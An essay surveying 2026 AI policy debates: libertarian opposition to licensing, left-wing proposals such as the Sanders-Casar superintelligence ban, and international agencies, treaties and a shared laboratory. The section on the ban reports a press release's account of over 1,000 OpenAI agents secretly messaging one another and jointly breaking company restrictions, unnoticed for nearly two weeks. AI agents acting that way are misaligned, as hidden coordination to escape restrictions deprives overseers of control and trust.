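Andreessen thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because software isn't alive and has no goals of its own. Even if he is right, this rules out only one kind of catastrophe. A terrorist could still use AI with no goals of its own to design a virus, if it was good enough at biology.

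The burden of a licensing rule also depends on how much AI it covers. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi observes that a limit on systems that might plausibly be superintelligent would leave ordinary AI alone. He says its loudest opponents don't expect such systems within the next few years, so by their own forecasts the limit would barely affect them in that time. He was defending a ban, but the same would be true of a narrow licensing rule. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that American leadership in AI depends on better ways to test, understand and secure frontier models. If so, some government testing could help growth, although it wouldn't follow that companies should need permission before release.

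### Fear of the state

In 2023, Thierer wrote that officials trying to avoid a hypothetical existential risk from AGI were on the way to creating "a very real existential risk" in the form of authoritarian control over computing and science. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he attacked progressives, conservative populists, national security hawks and AI companies for entertaining various forms of state ownership or partnership. He argued that officials who part-own AI companies must decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, replacing the competition that would have shown which ones worked. He prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everybody.

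Thierer allows some exceptions to permissionless innovation. His example in a 2023 study is pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, so even his case for precaution is about how a government might use AI.

Thierer has applied this distrust to a Republican administration too. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) records that Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another pro-market group, objected to the escalation "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy". In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer voiced concern about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". A party cue would have pushed a writer on the right towards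 defending the administration, so his response looks more like the result of a prior distrust of the state.

Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. He was writing about American law, so people in countries with different speech protections would need another basis for the same conclusion.

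The action against Anthropic is also a problem for opponents of licensing, because it shows that the government can act against a company without a licensing law. A statute could set written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal to the courts, and a company might be safer under those rules than under officials who improvise. Libertarians can reply that a government with a licensing law would keep all its old powers and gain a new one. That depends on whether Congress would limit the old powers in the same law.

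Someone who fears the state would still have reason to fear it after coming to believe that AI is dangerous, and might well fear it more. If the risk of state abuse rises with the risk of catastrophe, as in Colin's second calculation, evidence of danger alone may never justify licensing.

### Dean Ball's exception

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, distrusts the state about as much as Thierer does but reaches a different conclusion. He calls himself a classical liberal with conservative sympathies. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes, "I oppose literally almost all AI regulation." He rejects laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addiction, as well as pauses, bans and taxes to protect jobs. He also doubts that AI itself will try to kill anyone.

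He makes an exception for catastrophes that people cause by misusing advanced AI. He says that existing systems might already allow devastating cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, and he expects biological weapons to become a real problem soon. He argues that national defence is a large part of why states exist, so even a minimal state has a role in preventing these catastrophes.

Ball's economic reason is that companies can't pay for the worst harms. Suppose a criminal uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. The company is worth about $800 billion, so a lawsuit would bankrupt it long before it paid in full, and the remaining $4.2 trillion gives it no further reason to be careful. This is also an objection to relying on liability instead of licensing.

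He thinks the most important reason may be a practical one, that the national security agencies will notice what frontier AI can do and try to keep it for themselves, whatever libertarians say. He therefore wants private institutions to stand between the government and the companies, to reduce the danger while giving officials only limited control. He also accuses most other libertarians of denying that catastrophic risks exist and of playing them down in "increasingly rococo ways" as the evidence grew.

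Ball is accusing people who share his politics of solution aversion, and the charge has some support. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) treats much of the alarm about AI as a "technopanic". But Ball is giving an impression of his allies, not a measurement, and a person could sincerely have found the evidence weak in 2024. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer's general rule is to let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. If AI-assisted attacks on hospitals meet that description, Thierer and Ball disagree mainly about the facts and the remedy, not about how far to trust the state.

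Ball's paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, is mostly about whom the law should cover, though it is easy to mistake for a licensing proposal. Their sample wording would cover any company that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The law could then deal with everything risky the company does, including poor protection of its secrets and careless use of unreleased models inside the firm. A company might have to report regularly on any dangerous new capabilities in its systems, so regulators would never need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. If a company split itself into smaller firms to escape the law, courts could use existing doctrines to treat them as one.

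Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how the same framework could require as little as disclosure or as much as operating licences and the continuous inspection that nuclear plants face, with compulsory risk officers and outside audits in between. They say that some meaningful transparency requirement seems prudent, but they don't endorse the rest and warn that they may disagree with each other about the details. So the paper doesn't contradict Ball's opposition to most AI regulation. He is now willing to accept a limited role for the state because he takes the danger seriously, and he designed that role to prevent a larger one.

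### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the liability rules and emergency brake on computing power discussed earlier, starts from a techno-optimism closer to Andreessen's. Replying to the manifesto in 2023, he agreed that technology has done people enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought it mattered which technologies came first. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means speeding up inventions that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software mathematically proven secure. He prefers versions that don't put one authority in charge.

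If this worked, it would weaken the case for surveillance, because a city with clean air and fast vaccines has less need to watch everyone who might be able to make a virus. The approach lets people take catastrophic risk seriously without trusting regulators any more than before. But the vaccine has to be ready before the virus, and private companies may have little reason to pay for protection that benefits everybody. It is also hard to say what would count as a defence against a system much smarter than its makers, which is partly why Buterin later added his stronger measures.

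### Opposition without libertarianism

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing without assuming that markets work well or that governments can't be trusted. They worry mainly about the power of the companies that would hold the licences. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same tool, a person it wrongly rejects could be turned down everywhere. A few firms would also decide what chatbots may discuss and could influence the opinions of millions of users. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have academics, companies and non-profit groups all building and testing advanced models, with guardrails for open-source AI.

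Supporters of licensing can answer that high costs had already limited frontier AI to a few firms, so requiring a licence might not concentrate the industry much further. They can also answer that the government could require outside testing before granting a licence. Whether these answers are enough depends on how many competitors would have appeared without licensing, which nobody knows.

Thierer and Andreessen would agree with much of this argument, but so would many people on the left who want tighter control of big companies. A survey that counted everyone who opposes licensing as a libertarian would misclassify Narayanan and Kapoor.

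## What does the left want done about AI companies?

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing because they fear it would leave a few companies in control of AI. Much of the left shares this fear but wants the government to do far more. Its proposals include breaking up the companies, taking half their shares, halting data centre construction and banning the most powerful systems. Proponents of these ideas include trade unionists, socialists, anti-monopoly campaigners and progressive Democrats. They disagree about many things, including whether AI could kill everyone.

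Their shared reasoning starts with the cost of building AI. *Artificial Power*, by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, argues that ever larger models need enormous resources that a few firms already own. AI may then add to those firms' power. Employers who can use AI to replace or closely monitor staff have less need to bargain with them, and the firms can spend their profits on lobbying against new rules. On this view, safety tests don't solve the main problem, because the same people would still own a model after it passed.

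Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has urged his party to become "AI populists". He has said that AI will "make a few billionaires into trillionaires" while leaving millions of Americans poorer and less free (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). Some politicians seem to have followed voters on AI. When Tom Perriello began a campaign for Congress, he planned not to mention AI for several months, but he writes in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026) that voters asked about it at every event in his first week. People who attend a Democrat's campaign events aren't typical voters, however.

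This reasoning depends on the biggest companies staying ahead, but it doesn't require an estimate of p, the risk of catastrophe. Training costs fall quickly, and if cheap models keep catching up, power may not stay concentrated for as long as AI Now expects. The owners of the data centres would still charge whoever ran the models, though.

### Breaking up the companies

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, made the antitrust case in a 2023 New York Times essay. She argued that a handful of firms control the cloud services, computing power and data that AI developers need, and could use them to shut out rivals. In January 2024 her agency ordered several companies to hand over information about the deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic.

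Structural separation is a stronger remedy that bars a company from competing with businesses that depend on something it controls. Khan's academic work draws on older American examples, such as a 1906 law that barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A railway that owned a coal mine had an incentive to overcharge other mines. A cloud company with its own AI model has a similar incentive when a rival developer wants to rent its chips.

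The AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* suggests several ways to separate AI businesses from one another. Companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, might have to stay out of other AI markets. Chip designers might have to stop investing in AI developers, and Big Tech companies might have to give up their data centres. AI Now also wants "bright-line" rules that forbid certain conduct in advance, so that officials don't have to wait for harm to occur and then spend years proving it in court.

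These remedies would do little about catastrophic risk, and might increase it, because ten competing laboratories could be harder to slow down than three. Khan put the chance of an AI doomsday at about 15 per cent on a podcast in 2023, but her case for antitrust action depends little on that risk.

### Bargaining over AI at work

Unions have mostly sought control over how employers use AI, and have worried less about who trains it. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. American dockworkers struck in 2024 partly over automated cranes. A 2021 German law lets works councils, which represent employees inside a company, bring in an outside expert when the employer wants to introduce AI.

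A union can win protections like these without a law on frontier models, which may be why unions' attitudes to AI companies vary so much. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, formed a partnership with Microsoft in 2023 to give workers a say in how AI develops. Construction unions have often welcomed data centres because their members build them. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went beyond workplace issues and supported a California bill on catastrophic risk.

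### Public ownership

In June 2026, Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50 per cent stake in the major AI companies. His main justification, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), is that AI companies built their models from the public's writing, art and social media posts, so the public should own part of the result. The government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens. The president might nominate the board members, subject to Senate approval.

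The shares would go into a fund that could pay for Medicare and education or send money directly to citizens. Sanders compared it to Alaska's oil fund, which pays each resident about $1,000 a year. Paying the same amount to roughly 340 million Americans would cost about $340 billion a year. Since the public would own only half the shares, the companies would have to distribute about $680 billion in total. People who came to depend on the dividend might be reluctant to slow the companies down, just as Alaskans have a reason to favour drilling.

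A government could also build AI itself. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model they trained on a publicly funded supercomputer. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A public model might give schools and hospitals an alternative to renting one from Google, but it would probably lag well behind the most advanced models unless taxpayers spent as much as the companies do. Not everyone on the left wants the public sector to build AI. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls for public-centred innovation "without AI at the center".

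### Stopping data centres

A data centre needs land, power and permits, so a town council can block one of OpenAI's even though it has no influence over the company's research. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an anti-monopoly group, argues against the construction boom in *Data Centers and the AI Monopoly Race* (2026). It says developers use non-disclosure agreements and closed-door influence to win permits and subsidies, while communities supply the electricity and water.

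Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took the idea to Congress in March 2026 with a bill that would immediately stop companies building or upgrading large AI data centres. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the halt would last until Congress had passed laws providing for federal safety reviews, labour protections, community approval and environmental safeguards. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. The bill would also block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

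Restricting data centres affects useful AI as well as dangerous AI, since the same data centre can train a dangerous model or help a hospital read scans. Some people on the right also support restrictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon have allied against data centres.

### Is extinction a distraction?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, has long objected to talk of AI wiping out humanity. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on advanced AI in 2023, she and three co-authors replied that its letter focused on imagined future dangers and neglected existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and the concentration of power. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile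 Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse both help companies avoid accountability for harm the companies are already doing.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that claims about AI's transformative effects are central to AI companies' pitch to investors. In November 2026 the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to its *Featured Work*. She prefers established methods of risk assessment.

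Sanders treats the same warnings as another reason to restrain the companies. The data centre bill cites statements about danger by their chief executives and by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, quotes the bill's list of harms that a future law should prevent, which range from damage to working families to threats to "our privacy and civil rights, and the future of humanity".

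The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In their experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Congress has limited time, however, so legislators might still have to choose which risks to address.

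The claim that warnings about extinction serve AI companies was more persuasive in 2023, when Sam Altman was asking for a licensing agency, than it is when the proposed remedy is a ban. Investors might like to hear that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but presumably not that it should be banned. The warnings could also be true even if they are good marketing.

The two camps are closer on policy than their arguments suggest. Gebru and Torres think that trying to build a system for every purpose is itself unsafe, because engineers can't properly test something with no defined use. They want developers to build narrower systems. Developers who followed that advice would stop building AGI, as Sanders wants.

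### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI while a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote the rules.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later bill, as described by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, covers any system that beats humans in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

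The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, which is a tenth of SB 53's threshold and about half of what GPT-4 needed. By the usual estimation method, Apertus used roughly 6 × 10²⁴, so a model of its size would still be allowed. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter, which is a form of licence, to build or sell advanced AI, and a list of things could not be licensed at all. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

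That list includes systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or automate AI research. This is the part of the bill most open to attack. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, and that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research. If so, the permanent ban would already cover the models the temporary pause is meant to address. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to make an existing model legal, but only if someone knew how to remove its ability to do research without ruining it. By November, Casar was also talking about a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he thought some Republicans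 might support.

People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Their justification combines concerns about safety and corporate power. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents accessed the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and it presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Sanders adds that humanity's future shouldn't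 be in the hands of "Big Tech oligarchs".

Sanders is probably not using the danger of AI only to attack his opponents, since he has asked them to solve it. He has urged Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that he praised Ronald Reagan for making a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. His proposed ban on artificial superintelligence also fits badly with his own plan for public ownership, because it would outlaw the product that might make the public's shares most valuable. If he cared only about redistribution, he would have little reason to propose the ban. Still, his record can't rule out the reverse of solution aversion, in which he accepts the danger because it supports what he already wanted to do to large companies.

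Cappelletti also reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team. Others who take the risks seriously thought it went too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and would consider a pause lasting years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

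### Trusting the state

The left has its own reasons to fear the government. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King in the 1960s, and police forces and immigration agencies now buy AI for surveillance. Yet the Act would give a federal secretary complete access to AI laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The secretary could also change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology developed.

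Someone on the left can distrust the state as much as Colin did in the earlier example and still support licensing. Suppose they accept Colin's original figures, 5 per cent for catastrophe and 4 per cent for abuse by officials, but also see a 10 per cent chance that unregulated companies will abuse their power just as badly. If licensing cuts the risks of catastrophe and corporate abuse by 40 per cent each, it removes two points of catastrophe and four of corporate abuse but adds four points of government abuse, so overall risk falls by two points.

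This works only if the government restrains the companies. *AI First*, by the Climate and Community Institute, a left-wing think tank, argues that the federal government is propping up the AI industry by buying its products, particularly for military and surveillance uses, and by neglecting antitrust law. It also argues that investors with government connections shape policy from within, until AI seems "too strategic to fail". If that is right, a new Department of AI might protect the companies and take their technology for its own use.

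AI Now argues that corporate influence corrupted the government, so the public should take the government back. In its work on data centres, it blames decades of corporate entrenchment and says federal measures work best alongside stronger state and local control. Dividing authority would make it harder for one administration to abuse it. But corporate influence wasn't why the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King, and a government free of that influence could still spy on its critics.

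Bans on particular government uses deal with this problem more directly. In 2019, for example, San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition. The sponsors' summary of the Act contains no such limits. The summary does include an expert advisory board, which could warn the secretary that a model was dangerous but could do little to stop a secretary who wanted it anyway. Sanders's ownership plan has a similar weakness, because a president he opposes might choose the public's board members. Trump has shown interest in taking government stakes in AI companies.

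### Compromise with the industry

Democrats nearer the centre accept much of what progressives say about AI's dangers. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in June 2026 that AI's threats to national security, safety and the workforce were "growing by the day". But she wanted to address them "without smothering American innovation", and drafted a bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a federal standards centre within the Department of Commerce and independent organisations that would verify companies' safety work. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

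The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed that concession, and a commission of House Democrats said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Casar objects to relying on companies' voluntary commitments because, he says, no other industry gets to set rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

Trahan may trust the companies more than Casar does, or she may have written her draft to attract Republican votes, which any bill needed to pass because Republicans controlled Congress at the time. Her draft alone can't show which explanation is right.

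### Would the rules protect large companies?

Free-market critics reply that rules written against large companies often end up helping them, because they can afford lawyers that start-ups can't. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after enforcement began in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors. The market for those vendors became about 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google gained market share. The fall in the number of vendors was partly temporary.

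The objection applies well to the Act's charters, since a newcomer would have to pay for plans, inspections and approvals before earning anything from an advanced model. It applies less well to structural separation, which mainly restricts companies that are already large. Separation could still hurt challengers, though. OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and a strict ban on such investments might have left them unable to compete with Google's own laboratory, unless regulators had also split that laboratory from Google.

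A halt to data centre construction might be the policy that most benefits incumbents. Companies that already own large data centres would keep them, nobody could build competing ones, and the rent on each chip would probably rise. Sanders could answer that his ownership plan would give the public half of the gain.

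## Who wants a global AI agency or a shared laboratory?

The Sanders-Casar ban would bind only companies in the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anyone who wants a longer delay needs other countries to cooperate.

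Proposals for international cooperation differ in how much power governments would give up. A scientific panel would only advise them. An agency could inspect them, a treaty could forbid them to develop some systems, and a shared laboratory would take over some AI development.

The table compares one example each of a treaty, a shared laboratory and an agency. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worried about superintelligence for more than two decades. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by a Brussels think tank, proposes the laboratory. Belfield modelled his agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the table shows it with the IAEA's voting rules.

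| | Who belongs | Who decides | How it checks | What it can do to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts | Reviews existing research | Nothing |
| Inspection agency | Most countries | A board of 35 states | Remote monitoring, later inspections | Cut off their supply of chips |
| MIRI's treaty | Any country | The United States and China, by consensus | Chip tracking, inspectors, national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, sabotage, military strikes |
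| Shared laboratory | European countries and Canada | Member states, with votes partly weighted by investment | Audits by independent experts | Suspend or expel them |

### A panel that can only advise

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue where governments discuss AI governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires the panel to write one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can warn governments of a growing danger but can't tell them to license anything.

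The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote. In February 2026, however, the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and 2 against, the other from Paraguay. American allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The American delegation said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies".

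This objection is odd because the panel has no authority, but someone who distrusts international bodies might reasonably worry about what would follow it. The UN's climate panel also only assesses research, and governments signed a climate treaty four years after it was founded in 1988. Solution aversion would predict the same vote, since an administration that disliked the likely remedies would have reason to resist a body that documents the problem.

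In July 2026, the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI helped those who want stronger institutions. The *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also observed that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. If so, governments may have to act before scientists agree, and a panel that summarises existing research can't do much to help them.

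Developing countries have their own reasons to support the UN's efforts. Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large bloc of them, called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that inclusion is difficult to combine with expertise. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He warns that panels lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

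UN officials tend to believe in international institutions and also work for one, so their support for a larger UN role is weak evidence about AI. António Guterres, the secretary-general, said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

### An agency with inspectors

The IAEA dates from 1957 and has 178 member states. Its inspectors look for secret nuclear facilities and report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violator to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency can't punish violators itself. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, the two leading AI powers could each block their own punishment.

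Belfield's chip restrictions would avoid the Security Council, but they would work best against countries that import their chips. American companies design the most advanced chips and China makes some of its own, so the threat of restrictions would probably worry Brazil or Kenya more than the United States or China. A poorer country might see the agency as a way for the countries that already have frontier AI to decide who else may have it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same problem, because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Belfield's agency would also share the benefits of AI, but the countries with the best models would still have to agree to share them.

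Belfield would introduce inspections last. The IAEA took about thirteen years to settle its model inspection agreement, and Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. He suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres, where they could check a random sample of chips for tampering with the remote monitoring. This would limit how much they learned about a company's trade secrets.

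*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Supporters of an agency can reply that inspectors would count chips instead. That is a reasonable answer for now, but the same number of chips can produce a more capable model every year, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium is as dangerous today as it was in 1957. The agency would have to keep tightening its limits and getting its members to agree to them.

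Even so, several proposals are modeled on the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes one in which the United States and China would start negotiations immediately and the UN would convene an agency by 2028.

Many scientists who favour an agency belong to a tradition that goes back to Hiroshima. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb campaigned afterwards for international control of it, and from 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In March 2024 Bengio, Hinton and leading Chinese computer scientists signed a statement in Beijing that recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated to avert nuclear war. People in this tradition have to believe that scientists can speak frankly across borders and that inspections can catch cheating, but they don't have to trust a rival government.

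### The Baruch Plan

Supporters and opponents of a global agency both cite the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

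Supporters see the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a missed chance to prevent an arms race, and as evidence that a leading power can at least offer to share control. Opponents conclude that a country that is behind won't submit to an authority it expects its rival to dominate. The opponents have the better reading of 1946, but governments went on to found the IAEA in 1957 and open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Both were much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed, and neither stopped the superpowers from building more bombs, although they probably reduced the number of other countries that have them.

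### A treaty to stop development

MIRI's draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin, and it would rule out even a model the size of Switzerland's Apertus. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the training in writing. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

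Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about four years to reach the cap, so nobody could easily break it with unmonitored chips. But MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. After two years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over five months. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. MIRI calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but sees no alternative.

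An executive council would run the treaty. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would have no vote on the limits it placed on their own AI industries, and they could take part in the council's debates only if invited. MIRI defends this arrangement as reflecting where power lies, and would allow the council to add members.

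The vetoes also weaken verification. Any country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council must approve by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the treaty's technical body learns and having each run its own intelligence operation, which it would rely on heavily in practice.

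The draft's enforcement provisions would alarm many internationalists. Countries would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans, but as a last resort they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never signed. The other parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. MIRI cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. But attacking a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be much more believable against a weaker country.

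### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments that would run MIRI's council have started to talk about AI, but they have agreed on very little. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Their governments held a first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and settled on the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

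They met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes their public disagreement. After returning from the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

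None of this limits what either country may build. Supporters of a treaty can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit nuclear missiles, and that MIRI's own plan begins with confidence-building measures. But nine years would be a very long wait if superintelligence is close.

The talks help clarify what American nationalists object to. The Trump administration voted against a UN panel that has no power over anyone, yet it negotiated directly with its main rival. A president can control a two-way deal and walk away from it, whereas an international body might begin to act independently. People can therefore distrust such bodies and still support a treaty, and a survey that asked about "international cooperation" in general would not distinguish between the two.

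China may support global AI rules as much out of self-interest as internationalism. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. A country that is behind in frontier AI could also gain from rules that hold back the leader.

### A shared laboratory

People use "CERN for AI" to mean several different institutions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a project that supplies computing power to researchers, one that trains frontier models and one that studies how to make AI safe. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would combine elements of all three. The countries of the EU and the European Economic Area would found it with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

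Each member would nominate a political representative to the laboratory's board, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the director and approve significant decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but would stay out of daily management. Companies could advise but not vote. Other countries could pay for a lower tier of membership limited to less sensitive work. The board could suspend a member's votes, or expel the member for something as serious as passing on technology without permission.

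The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, so Europe might well spend that much and still not catch up. The laboratory also wouldn't restrain other developers, so it would reduce the danger from American and Chinese models only if their developers adopted its safety research.

Supporters of a shared European AI laboratory mostly want Europe to be richer and less dependent on foreign technology, which makes it closer to a national project than a global one. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in July 2024 to pool Europe's AI resources in a similar way to CERN, according to The Next Web (2024). She supported pooling power before she took an interest in AI. As a German minister in 2011, she said her aim was a "United States of Europe", though she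 later softened this. European federalists have favoured joint institutions since the 1940s, so a shared laboratory suits them whether or not AI is dangerous.

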